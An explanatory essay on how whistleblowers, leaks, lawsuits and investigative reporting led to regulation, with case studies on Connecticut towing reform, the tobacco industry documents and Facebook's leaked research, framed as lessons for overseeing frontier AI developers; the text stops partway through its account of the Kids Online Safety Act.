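# How whistleblowers and investigative reporting led to regulation in other industries, and what that implies for frontier AI

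## The steps from exposure to oversight

Many laws on dangerous products and dishonest accounting followed a scandal in which an employee or a reporter revealed what a company already knew. This happened with cigarettes, cars, medicines, aircraft and corporate accounting. Other scandals were front-page news for a few weeks but did not change the law. Why some scandals lead to laws and others do not is now a practical question for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they hold most of the evidence about whether those models are safe.

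Exposure means making public something a company knew and had not disclosed, whether through an insider, a leak or reporting. The insider is often a whistleblower, meaning a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Formal oversight means legal duties on companies, with a public body able to check and enforce them. Oversight needs both the duties and the public body, because without the body compliance depends on the company's good faith, and without the duties the body can only give advice. Transfer is the move from exposure to formal oversight.

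### Four outcomes

Newsrooms use the word "impact" for almost anything that happens after a story. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, keeps a public list of its impact that includes letters from lawmakers to federal departments, new bills, enacted laws and the indictment of a businessman whose ransomware-recovery firm it had investigated in 2019. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Case for Media Impact* describes a prime minister's resignation and government inquiries that followed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies. These effects are all real, but few of them change what companies must do. Sorting the results of an exposure into four kinds helps show which ones do. Connecticut, where the legislature rewrote the law on towed cars in 2025 after a newspaper investigation, has an example of each kind.

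Complaints often change nothing. Between 2021 and 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses towing companies, conducted 17 investigations into drivers' complaints about a single company, MyHoopty. ProPublica found that most of the investigations ended without any action.

Sometimes exposure leads only to a penalty for one company. ProPublica reported that, before the new law took effect, the DMV fined Lombard Motors and a sister company a total of $5,000 for overcharging and ordered Lombard to return more than $1,000 to vehicle owners. All other towing companies continued to operate under the same rules. Even a settlement worth billions does not by itself bind a company's competitors.

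Since October 2025, new rules have required every towing company in Connecticut to accept credit cards and to wait at least 30 days before selling a car. The state still learns of violations mainly when someone notices one and complains.

The most far-reaching step is a new duty that lets outsiders verify what a company says. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Reforming the Motor Vehicle Towing Statutes* (2025), the official summary of the new law, describes several such duties. Before hooking up a car on private land, a towing company must take at least two photographs that show the reason for the tow and the condition of the vehicle. It must keep them for three years and give the vehicle's owner free copies. If it cannot produce a photograph showing the reason, the law presumes that the tow was illegal unless the company proves otherwise. The landowner or an authorised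 agent must also sign a form for each tow, under penalty of false statement. One statute can contain both rules of conduct and duties of this sort, and readers can seldom tell from a headline about tough new rules whether anybody can check that companies follow them.

### The American institutions

Congress, the national legislature of the United States, has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Each state also has its own legislature. Lawmakers do most of their detailed work in committees, small groups with a fixed subject such as transport or finance. A congressional committee revises bills in its field and largely decides whether the full chamber votes on them. It can also run a legislative investigation, in which it requests documents, takes testimony and publishes findings. The majority party chairs the committees, so it mostly decides what they investigate.

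A committee's strongest tool is the subpoena, a legally binding order to hand over documents or testify. Anyone who defies it risks prosecution for contempt. Lawmakers can't compel an answer with an ordinary letter, such as the one forty Democrats in Congress sent to the Department of Homeland Security asking why immigration agents had detained American citizens. ProPublica had counted more than 500 citizens detained.

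A statute is a law that the legislature passes and the president, or a state's governor, signs. An agency rule is a regulation that a government department writes under powers a statute gives it. Companies must obey both. An agency can change its rule without a legislative vote, but the rule cannot go further than the statute allows, and a later statute overrides it. For example, a Connecticut DMV rule required towing companies to let drivers retrieve only property essential to someone's health or welfare, until a 2025 statute gave drivers access to everything they had left in the car.

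Most bills never reach a final vote, so sponsors try to attach their measures to a must-pass bill, such as a budget.

### Seven steps, and who acts at each

1. Evidence. An employee, a reporter or a lawyer in a lawsuit obtains documents or testimony that will stand up when the company denies the story.
2. Delivery to authorities. The source or the reporter gets the material to people with power to act on it: regulators, prosecutors, lawmakers.
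3. Survival of retaliation. The source withstands dismissal, lawsuits or attacks on their character for long enough to testify, with help from lawyers and from any anti-retaliation protection, meaning a law that forbids punishing a whistleblower and provides a remedy when it happens.
4. Legislative investigation. A committee tests the story, adds documents that only a subpoena can reach, and puts company executives on the record.
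5. A drafted remedy. Lawmakers and their staff, often borrowing from advocates or officials who have worked on the problem for years, turn the grievance into the text of a law.
6. Enactment. Both chambers pass the same text and the president or governor signs it.
7. Enforcement. An agency inspects, investigates complaints and imposes penalties, and courts settle the disputes.

The steps usually happen in this order, but not always. A draft law can sit for years before a scandal gets it passed, and retaliation can begin before a source has disclosed anything.

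### Connecticut's towing law

Connecticut passed its first law on abandoned cars in 1921, to get them off the streets. Lawmakers later shortened the waiting period, and from 1999 a towing company could ask to sell a car worth $1,500 or less 15 days after towing it. Massachusetts, Rhode Island and New York require at least 60 days, the Connecticut Mirror noted (CT Mirror, 2025). Melissa Anderson lost a 1998 Dodge Neon under the Connecticut law. MyHoopty towed it from her apartment complex in December 2021 because her temporary parking pass had expired. The company valued the car at $600, half of what she had paid less than three months earlier, and sold it to a salvage yard for $800. Its owner declined to discuss her case and said that most of the cars the company sells are in severe disrepair.

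The evidence took two and a half years to gather. In the summer of 2022, a source called a Connecticut Mirror reporter with a tip, and the reporter asked the DMV for the one-page forms that towing companies use to request permission to sell a car. The DMV quoted $47,000, which it later called an error. By ProPublica's account, the newsroom's lawyer appealed to the state's Freedom of Information Commission and settled on $1,900. The first forms arrived in May 2023, heavily redacted and many of them handwritten. While the reporters waited for more, they used police logs, which existed because towing companies must tell the local police about each tow within two hours. In the logs for the town of Hamden, more than half of 1,082 tows were from one apartment complex.

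Only part of this was exposure in the strict sense, since anyone could have read the 15-day rule in the statute book. But the companies had not advertised how they used the rule. They set low valuations, demanded cash, and refused to release a car to a buyer who held the title but had not yet registered it.

The reporters delivered their findings by publishing them on Sunday 5 January 2025, three days before the legislature opened its session. Drivers had already tried complaining to the DMV. Anderson had filed a complaint in early 2023 without success, and the DMV's commissioner, Tony Guerrera, told the reporters before publication that the 15-day window "strikes the right balance". The day after publication, according to ProPublica (2025), Guerrera promised a comprehensive review and the speaker of the state House called the issue a priority. Lawmakers introduced at least two bills within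 days.

The main witnesses in this case were relatively safe from retaliation because they were car owners, with no job in the industry to lose. Even so, one man told lawmakers that he and his siblings were afraid to visit their father's apartment complex in case a company towed their cars without cause. A year later, two tenants in New Haven said their car had vanished the day after they canvassed for a tenants' union, and they blamed their landlord. Neither the landlord nor the towing company answered ProPublica's questions.

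Legislators also did little investigating of their own, because the reporters had already done most of it. The Transportation Committee held a public hearing on 10 March 2025. ProPublica reported that drivers, insurers and Guerrera spoke for a bill, while landlords and towing companies opposed it. Republican leaders asked for a further hearing on a DMV employee who internal investigators had found was trading favours with a towing company for cheap cars. The employee denied wrongdoing. The DMV had known of the findings since 2020, when a prosecutor declined to bring charges, but CT Mirror reported that it dismissed him only in November 2025, after the newsrooms had published the story.

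Part of the remedy dated from 2023, when Representative Roland Lemar proposed a bill to require 24 hours' notice of a tow and a choice of payment methods. It passed its committee, but towing companies and property managers fought it and the House never voted on it. The 2025 bill went much further, and lawmakers bargained over it for weeks. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2025) summary, the House amendment removed a 24-hour notice requirement and allowed towing companies to authorise some tows on a landowner's behalf, which the earlier text had prohibited. The industry also won higher rates. The maximum for towing a heavy-duty vehicle rose from $390 to $700 an hour, pending a new schedule. The president of the towing association, who had opposed the bill in March, endorsed it in May.

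The bill then became law quickly. According to the bill history for the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Reforming the Motor Vehicle Towing Statutes* (2025), the House passed it on 22 May, the Senate passed it on 30 May, and the governor signed it on 10 June, just over five months after the first story. ProPublica reported that the Senate vote was 33 to 3. Senator Christine Cohen, the committee's co-chair, later said the press reports had "prompted us to take action".

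Enforcement has gone less smoothly. The law took effect on 1 October 2025 and raised the DMV's maximum civil penalty from $1,000 to $5,000. In April 2026 ProPublica and the Connecticut Mirror reported that some companies still demanded cash, closed before drivers could collect their cars and towed from lots without warning signs. The DMV said that it had received no complaints of companies breaking the new law, and that complaints about towing had fallen to seven since October, from 32 between October 2024 and March 2025. The drop could reflect fewer abuses, or it could be that people do not complain. Elias Natal, one of the New Haven tenants, paid nearly $500 in cash to recover a Buick and never filed a complaint. Police logged 64 tows at his apartment complex in the five months after the law took effect, about 13 a month, compared with roughly four a month from 2022 to 2024, but tows fell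 at a public housing complex in Waterbury.

Some of the problems predated the new law. Towing companies had long been required to pass unclaimed sale proceeds to the state, but the DMV had never set up a process for doing so, and the treasurer had no record of receiving any. The Connecticut DMV website now directs companies to the treasurer's office to set up an account. The DMV was also responsible for checking each company's valuation against the car's book value. When the newsrooms analysed about 6,000 of the sale forms, they found 362 cars valued at exactly $1,500, the maximum value for the quick sale, and at least 150 valued at less than a third of their book price although the state had no record of an accident.

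Lawmakers returned to the problem in 2026. A working group of companies, consumer advocates and officials failed to agree, so Guerrera submitted recommendations without the whole group's support. The resulting provisions were included in a broad motor-vehicle bill, which the House passed by 147 votes to 2, as CT Mirror reported. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Revising Various Motor Vehicle Statutes* (2026), companies must generally upload details of each tow to a public website within 48 hours, the sale process starts after 30 days for every car, and a car less than 15 model years old must first go to public auction. In effect, legislators replaced the company's estimate of a car's value with the car's age, which anybody can look up. Raphael Podolsky, a consumer advocate in the working group, told ProPublica (2026) that the website would mostly save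 the companies paperwork and make the DMV's monitoring easier, while drivers without internet access might never see it.

### When the company holds the evidence

Reporters could document towing in Connecticut because the companies had to file a form with the state before each sale and notify the police of each tow. Freedom-of-information laws give the public access to government records, but generally not to those of private companies. A frontier AI developer keeps its safety test results, incident records and staff objections in private files, as the cigarette makers, Facebook and Boeing did with their evidence. Outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish, unless an employee brings material out, a lawsuit forces its release or a committee subpoenas it.

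This makes surviving retaliation and compelling documents more important, and Connecticut hardly tested either step. It also makes a rule of conduct less useful by itself. A driver knows whether the towing company accepted a credit card, but if a law requires a developer to run a safety test and leaves the reporting to the developer, the regulator has nothing to compare the report with.

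## Getting evidence that survives denial, as with the tobacco documents

By 1994 the dangers of cigarettes were well known. The Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. But smokers had been suing the manufacturers since 1954 without collecting any money, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, did not regulate cigarettes. Outsiders lacked proof of how much the companies had known about their product, and when.

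### What a company's own papers can prove

Epidemiologists can show that a product kills people, but not that its maker knew. In 1970 David Hardy, a tobacco industry lawyer, warned Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette company, about papers that "tended to establish actual knowledge" of the danger. Hardy wrote that such papers would help a smoker win compensation and could support punitive damages. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) reproduce the letter in *Decades of Deceit*. They represented the state of Minnesota against the industry, so their account is partisan, but most of their evidence comes from the companies' files.

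The companies' legal defence depended on what was known about the risks of smoking. In early lawsuits they argued that nobody had proved smoking harmful and that they could not have foreseen the harm. A jury sided with R.J. Reynolds in 1960, although one of the company's scientists had reviewed the research in 1953 and found that clinical studies tended to confirm the link with lung cancer. By the 1980s the companies were arguing instead that everybody knew the risks and smokers chose to take them. Evidence of addiction threatened that defence too. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations arm, passed on a law firm's warning: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'."

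Regulators needed the same kind of proof, because under American law a product can count as a drug if its maker intends it to affect the body. The FDA told Congress in March 1994 that manufacturers might be controlling nicotine levels to sustain addiction, but it had little direct evidence of what they intended. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) quotes a 1969 document in which William Dunn of Philip Morris accepted that smoke was a drug but advised colleagues not to promote it as one, because of the "dangerous FDA implications".

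The most famous sentence in the tobacco documents dates from July 1963, when Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Yeaman then listed lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema as effects of smoking, but this list is often misread. The text in PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* introduces it as what "we will assume" the Surgeon General's committee will say, while The New York Times, in a story the Roanoke Times reprinted as *Tobacco Company Kept Studies Quiet* (1994), presented it as the company's own finding. The addiction sentence has no such qualification, and elsewhere in the memo Yeaman thought the odds were "greatly against" clearing cigarette smoke of a role in cancer. The memo was damaging enough when quoted accurately, and misquoting a document lets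 a company truthfully deny what was reported.

A company can also dismiss a single memo as one lawyer's opinion. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), in the Journal of the American Medical Association, made that harder by analysing company documents from 1962 to 1984. Throughout those years, employees of Brown & Williamson and its British parent treated nicotine as the reason people smoke, and in the early years officials wrote explicitly of addiction. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a dated series of test results and staff warnings. Outside researchers can test a model after its release, but those tests can't show what the company knew beforehand.

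### From a Louisville law firm to Congress

Merrell Williams, a former drama teacher with a few paralegal classes, took a $9-an-hour job in 1988 at Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, Brown & Williamson's law firm in Louisville, Kentucky. He sorted company records for lawyers defending the company against lawsuits by cancer patients. Over four years he smuggled out thousands of pages in the lining of an overcoat, under a weight-loss corset and in baggy trousers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013).

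Williams got the papers out but struggled to find anyone who would use them. He approached an investigative reporter, an anti-smoking group and a federal prosecutor without success. After the firm laid him off, a Louisville lawyer demanded $2.5 million from Brown & Williamson on his behalf. The company responded with an injunction that barred Williams from discussing the papers even with that lawyer. He finally found Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had grown rich suing asbestos companies. Scruggs and Mike Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, flew the documents to Washington and gave them to Representative Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health.

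Waxman had just held the hearing that made the papers so damaging. On 14 April 1994, the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies testified together before Congress for the first time, under oath. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive. Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson answered, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive", according to the transcript quoted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*, and the others gave nearly the same answer. The subcommittee also pressed the executives for their internal research. Members threatened a subpoena when James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds refused to hand over trade secrets, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994).

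The New York Times published its story on the leaked papers about three weeks later, so readers could compare Sandefur's sworn testimony with Yeaman's memo. If the memo had come out first, the executives could have prepared a more careful answer. Even so, the phrase "I believe" gave them some protection. The Justice Department later investigated the executives for perjury but never brought charges.

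Brown & Williamson would not comment on the documents, but it wrote to the newspaper suggesting that a former law-firm employee had stolen them and that attorney-client privilege might cover some of them. Both claims implied that the documents were real, which would have made it hard for the company to call them fake. The newspaper's lawyer replied that the Kentucky injunction bound only the parties to that lawsuit.

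The company next served subpoenas on Waxman and Wyden, ordering them to bring the papers to its lawyers' offices. In *Maddox v. Williams* (Greene, 1994), a federal judge threw the subpoenas out. The Constitution forbids courts to question members of Congress about their legislative work, and Greene held that this protection covers documents a committee is using, even if somebody else obtained them illegally. Greene also noted that a ruling for the company would let any business bury evidence of a danger to the public by calling it stolen. The appeals court upheld the order in 1995, in an opinion by Judge Silberman.

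None of this protected Williams. Greene did not say whether the company could collect damages from him, and its lawyers were already using his finances against him. Scruggs had bought Williams a house and a 30-foot sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year. A company lawyer asked during sworn testimony what the money was for. The payments would have badly damaged a witness relying on memory, but the Yeaman memo was authentic no matter who had taken it.

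### A library takes custody

In May 1994 a box of about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The return address read "Mr. Butts", after a cartoon cigarette. Journalists and lawyers began asking to see it. *The Cigarette Papers* (Weiner, 1996) reports that Glantz's office was too small for visitors, so he moved the box to the university library, which already had a tobacco archive.

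Brown & Williamson's lawyers came to the library in February 1995, inspected the papers and demanded them back, which, as Glantz remarked, settled any question of authenticity. They also asked for the names of everyone who had read them. The library refused, and the company sent investigators to watch the reading room and sued. Its property claim was clearly weak because the library held only copies, and nothing was missing from the company's files. Because librarians had also begun scanning the pages for a CD-ROM and a website, the company had to persuade a court to stop a publication, which American judges very rarely do.

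It did win some delay. A court barred the university from displaying the papers for three months, and extensions kept them closed until late June 1995. On 29 June the California Supreme Court refused another. The court gave no reasons and did not address the merits, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *School wins right to display controversial tobacco documents* (1995). People still often describe the decision as a ruling for the public's right to know. The university put documents online within a day. Users requested more than 52,000 of them in the first five weeks, and recalling the papers was no longer practical.

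A private individual could hardly have paid for that defence. More than two dozen publishers rejected a book by Glantz and four colleagues about the documents. Several gave commercial reasons, but an editor at the New Press told Weiner that ten lawyers in a row had predicted a lawsuit, which the small publisher could not afford even if it won. The University of California Press accepted the book with the backing of the university's lawyers. CBS, though far richer than the New Press, had meanwhile cancelled an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former Brown & Williamson executive whom the company later tried to discredit.

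### Discovery in Minnesota

Leaked papers show only what the leaker could reach. Litigants can get much more through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. When Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the tobacco industry in August 1994, many lawyers thought the existing papers were enough. The companies offered to hand over only what they had already produced elsewhere, but Minnesota refused. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages in litigation before 1994, and it produced more than four million in the Minnesota case. All the defendants together produced about 35 million.

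The companies had long relied on making this kind of search ruinously expensive. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds said in 1988 that the company won by making its opponent spend all of his money, and the firm behind the most successful smokers' lawsuit of the 1980s gave up in 1993 after ten years. In Minnesota, the companies' lawyers objected that they did not understand phrases such as "smoking and health". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that, in a $10 billion libel suit against the broadcaster ABC, Philip Morris supplied 25 boxes of documents on red paper that could not be photocopied. Philip Morris later sent white copies.

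An index to a collection that size can be as valuable as the documents themselves. The trial judge calculated that five lawyers would need nine years to read nine million pages. R.J. Reynolds had spent $90 million indexing its own files. Minnesota fought for sixteen months, through eight court orders and appeals up to the US Supreme Court, to get the companies' indexes, and its lawyers used them to find out which papers the companies were withholding.

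Most of the remaining fight was over attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications about legal advice from disclosure to an opponent. Tobacco companies had sent scientific work through their lawyers and then claimed privilege over it. According to a handwritten 1978 note in Lorillard's files, the industry had "abdicated" the direction of research to the lawyers. Minnesota's courts rejected many of the privilege claims because science is not legal advice, and others because the privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. These rulings released about 40,000 documents near the end of the trial. One was an R.J. Reynolds scientist's 1955 summary of cancer studies, which lawyers had kept for forty years.

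Williams had taken his papers from a law firm, so they were open to the same objection. Discovery could overcome that objection, because once a judge had rejected a privilege claim, the state could use the document without defending how anyone had obtained it, and could make a company witness explain it under oath. But discovery can recover only documents that still exist. Thomas Osdene, a senior Philip Morris scientist, had written a note about shipping documents to a research centre in Cologne and destroying important letters sent to his home. When questioned about the note before the trial, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

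### Keeping the papers public

Companies usually settle such lawsuits on condition that the evidence stays secret, but Minnesota insisted on making it public. Under the settlement of May 1998, the industry agreed to keep the documents open to the public for ten years in two depositories, in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. It also agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million.

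Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already settled when 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998, which the Los Angeles Times valued at $206 billion. The companies agreed to make annual payments and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters. They also had to post documents from the lawsuits on their own websites until June 2010, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. According to the UCSF Library, a foundation financed by the settlement then paid UCSF to build a permanent archive, which opened in 2002 with 40 million pages. Researchers therefore still had the documents after the companies were no longer required to post them.

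The federal government extended that duty. The Justice Department sued the industry in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had misled the public for decades. Her ruling required them to publish documents from smoking lawsuits until 2021. UCSF (2011) announced that four companies had also agreed, in a 2011 consent order, to pay $6.9 million to improve access to the documents. Kessler had also ordered the companies to advertise the truth about their products, but *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that appeals delayed the first advertisements until November 2017.

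The archive is still incomplete. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, which used it to study the industry's lobbying of a scientific committee, found that companies were withholding drafts of their presentations as privileged or confidential.

### Why a regulator took fifteen years

By 1998 the states had money, advertising limits and a document archive, but no formal oversight of the industry. The Master Settlement Agreement is a contract that states enforce in court, and it gave no public body the power to inspect factories or review new cigarettes. Congress did not create that power until 2009, and most of the delay had little to do with evidence.

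Waxman lost his chairmanship when Republicans won the House in November 1994. Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican who had defended the industry at the April hearing, took over the full committee. The FDA tried to act without Congress. In August 1996 it issued a rule that treated nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, and restricted sales and marketing to minors. Company documents were central to the agency's argument that manufacturers intended nicotine's effects.

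The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck the rule down 5–4 in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. The majority reasoned that the FDA's statute would require it to ban a drug device as dangerous as a cigarette. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so the majority concluded that Congress had not meant to give the FDA authority over them. The majority accepted that smoking was a grave threat to health and did not have to decide what the companies had intended. Better documents would not have changed the result, because the FDA lacked statutory authority over tobacco.

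Congress had already passed up a chance to write a law giving the FDA authority over tobacco. In June 1997 the industry and a group of state attorneys general proposed a $368.5 billion deal that included FDA authority and limits on future lawsuits. The deal needed legislation, but senators made the bill tougher, the companies campaigned against it, and it failed in June 1998. The states then settled with the companies without Congress, which removed much of the pressure for a federal law. The Senate voted for FDA authority in 2004 as part of a corporate tax bill, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it. The House passed a version in 2008 under threat of a presidential veto. In 2009 Waxman was chairman again, now of the full committee, and a new president supported the bill.

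The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, signed on 22 June 2009, requires companies to give the FDA their ingredient lists and their new research on health effects and addiction. The agency inspects factories and must authorise new products before sale. The Act also required the agency to reissue most of the 1996 marketing rule. The research requirement is a verification duty, under which companies must give the regulator papers like those Williams hid under a corset.

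### Lawsuits, leaks and the market leader

Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* calls litigation "the driving force" in making tobacco a national issue. The page counts support that view, since Williams supplied about 4,000 pages and Minnesota's lawsuit produced 35 million. Lawsuits also produced the settlement money and the document archive, neither of which a newspaper could have demanded.

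But the leak came first and helped the lawsuits. Ciresi and colleagues, who had good reason to credit discovery, write that revelations in 1994 "ignited" the states' litigation, citing Waxman's hearings, the FDA's disclosures and the Williams papers. Those papers also showed how deeply lawyers were involved in research, which was the subject of Minnesota's later fight over privilege. Mississippi's lawyers had been planning their case before the leak became public, so the leak did not cause the lawsuits. It probably made them look winnable, and discovery then supplied most of the proof, though neither could give the FDA its authority.

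Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, supported the 2009 Act. Its smaller rivals complained that advertising limits and product reviews would lock in its lead. Some called the bill the Marlboro Monopoly Act. On this view, the market leader secured a law that protected its position, and the exposures of the 1990s were irrelevant.

The commercial motive was real and probably helped the bill pass. A cigarette maker could also accept the terms: the FDA may not ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero, and the Act's ban on flavoured cigarettes left out menthol. But the commercial motive doesn't easily explain the timing. Philip Morris had about as much to gain from a frozen market in the 1990s, yet it joined the lawsuit against the 1996 rule. According to the transcript on Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, the company's president told the 1994 hearing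 that cigarettes were not addictive and noted that the FDA and the courts had repeatedly rejected calls for the agency to regulate them. The company changed its position around 2000, after its files had become public and it had agreed to pay the states billions of dollars. By then staying unregulated had become expensive, in large part because of the documents.

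## Delivering evidence to several authorities at once, as with the Facebook Files

Merrell Williams offered the tobacco papers to one recipient after another, and a reporter, a campaign group and a prosecutor all turned him down. Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, went to several recipients at once. By the end of that year her documents or testimony had reached a financial regulator, a newspaper, a group of newsrooms, and lawmakers in Washington, London and Brussels. They all learned much the same things about Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, but they had very different powers to act on what they learned.

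### Who received what

Haugen worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, which was responsible for limiting election misinformation and incitement. Facebook broke up the team after the 2020 US election, and around that time she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. At the time, employees could read research that other teams had posted on the company's internal network, even if it was unrelated to their jobs. Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages, mostly by photographing her screen.

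Haugen got legal help from Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers. In September 2021 its lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what companies tell investors. The SEC has no authority over how Instagram, which Facebook owns, treats teenagers, so the lawyers compared Facebook's internal findings with its public statements and argued that it had misled shareholders. Going to the SEC also gave Haugen some legal protection. Federal law forbids employers to punish people for reporting to the agency, but it doesn't clearly protect someone who gives company documents to a newspaper. The SEC also pays for some tips. It can subpoena records and fine companies, but it investigates in private and often takes years. None of the payments or court orders described below came from the SEC.

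The Journal could reach the public immediately. It began its series, the Facebook Files, on 13 September and ran the story about Instagram and teenagers the next day. Its reporters could check the documents against interviews, but they could not compel Facebook to answer questions or hand over anything more.

Haugen's lawyers also gave Congress copies of the documents with some names removed, and a consortium of 17 American news organisations obtained those copies. The consortium published most of its stories on or around 25 October. The extra reporters covered subjects that the Journal had given less space, such as Facebook's weak moderation in languages other than English. But because dozens of stories came out within a few days, they competed with one another for readers.

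By then Haugen had identified herself on television and, on 5 October, testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), by the American privacy group EPIC, quotes her as telling senators that "Facebook has repeatedly misled the public about what its own research reveals". *Protecting Kids Online* (2021), the Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, lists seventeen senators present, ten of them Republicans. Congress could subpoena the company and pass new laws. Its members could also use the papers without fear of being sued, as Brown & Williamson had learned in 1994. But no bill on the subject was close to a vote.

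On 25 October Haugen gave evidence to a committee of both houses of the British Parliament that was already examining a draft Online Safety Bill, and on 8 November to the European Parliament committee that was amending the Digital Services Act. On 1 December she returned to Washington to testify before a House subcommittee, where she accused Facebook of sacrificing "our safety and security" for profit (Haugen, 2021, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*).

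### One in three of which girls?

The most repeated finding from the documents came from a 2019 slide headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, a blog post that collects the leaked slides, the slide summarised a survey of 22,410 users in six countries. The survey asked users whether they had experienced each of a dozen problems, such as loneliness, anxiety or poor body image. It then asked those who reported a problem whether Instagram made them feel better or worse, or had no effect.

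After the leak, Facebook's head of research published the survey answers in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). Among teenage girls who said they had body image problems, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. That leaves 32.5% who felt worse, which matches the slide's figure of one in three.

The percentage came from a small number of girls. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, which adds the company's notes to the slides, explains that the survey asked each person a random subset of the questions. Fewer than 150 girls across the six countries answered the questions about body image, so fewer than 50 gave the answer that made headlines. Even a true random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about seven and a half percentage points either way, and this sample was less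 reliable because the researchers had not adjusted it to represent Instagram's users.

The figure lost its qualifications in stages. Facebook's researchers did not say in their headline that it covered only teen girls with body image problems, although colleagues who knew the survey would have understood this. The Journal quoted the headline and added that the slide was "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues". Many later reports dropped that clause. A story on the research by the radio station Michigan Public (2021) gave the widely reported version as "30% of teen girls felt Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies". This wording includes girls with no body image problem. If half of all girls had such problems, the true share would be nearer one in six.

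Raychoudhury was right to object to this, but some of the other objections were weaker. Raychoudhury pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt, and that the research did not measure cause and effect. But that limitation applies equally to the girls' reports that Instagram helped them. The company also chose denominators that suited it. The Journal had reported that 13% of British and 6% of American users with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that the figure was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, which can also be true because that group includes teenagers without suicidal thoughts.

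The survey matters more as evidence of what staff had told their colleagues than as a measurement of harm. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health, without mentioning the body image findings. Besides the findings on 150 girls, The Wall Street Journal (2021) described focus groups, diary studies, and surveys of tens of thousands of people that Facebook had matched with records of their time on Instagram. As with the tobacco papers, a series of documents was harder to dismiss than one slide. Facebook also confirmed that the two sets of slides were real by publishing them with its own notes.

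### Drafts that predated the leak

Haugen shouldn't be credited with the EU's Digital Services Act, even though the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its text in April 2022, less than six months after she testified. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed it in December 2020, nine months before the first Journal story. That draft already included the verification duties that Haugen's documents seemed to show were needed. It required the largest platforms to assess the risks their services created, pay for an independent audit every year, and open data to approved researchers. It also allowed fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

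The changes made after her testimony were narrower. The final text bans profiling-based advertising to minors, prohibits designs that manipulate users, and lets researchers at some nonprofits, not only universities, apply for data. It also requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of serious harm to a person's "physical and mental well-being", wording that closely fits the Instagram research. But campaigners were already pressing for limits on targeted advertising before the leak, and members of the European Parliament had filed most of their amendments by July 2021. Haugen probably made it harder to weaken the bill, though no one can confidently attribute a particular clause to her.

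The British law has a similar history. The government published its plans for regulating online harms in 2019 and a draft bill in May 2021. The draft required platforms to assess risks to children and let Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information and fine companies up to 10% of their turnover. It also included a reserve power to prosecute senior managers whose companies withheld information, but ministers did not expect to use it for about two years.

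That delay is the part of the bill that Haugen's evidence is most likely to have changed. Ten days after she testified, Nadine Dorries, the minister responsible for the bill, told the same committee that the delay should be far shorter. The bill that reached Parliament in March 2022 cut it to two months. The committee's report of December 2021 also drew on Haugen's evidence when it urged that the law address how platforms are designed, not only individual posts. Later amendments had other causes. In September 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, and in early 2023 a revolt by the government's own members of Parliament led it to extend managers' criminal liability to some failures to protect children. The bill became law in October 2023.

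### Votes in Congress, but no law

American lawmakers were at a much earlier stage. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the Democrat and the Republican who had led the Senate hearing, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Its central provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against listed harms to minors. Versions of the bill would also have made large platforms publish yearly reports based on an independent audit.

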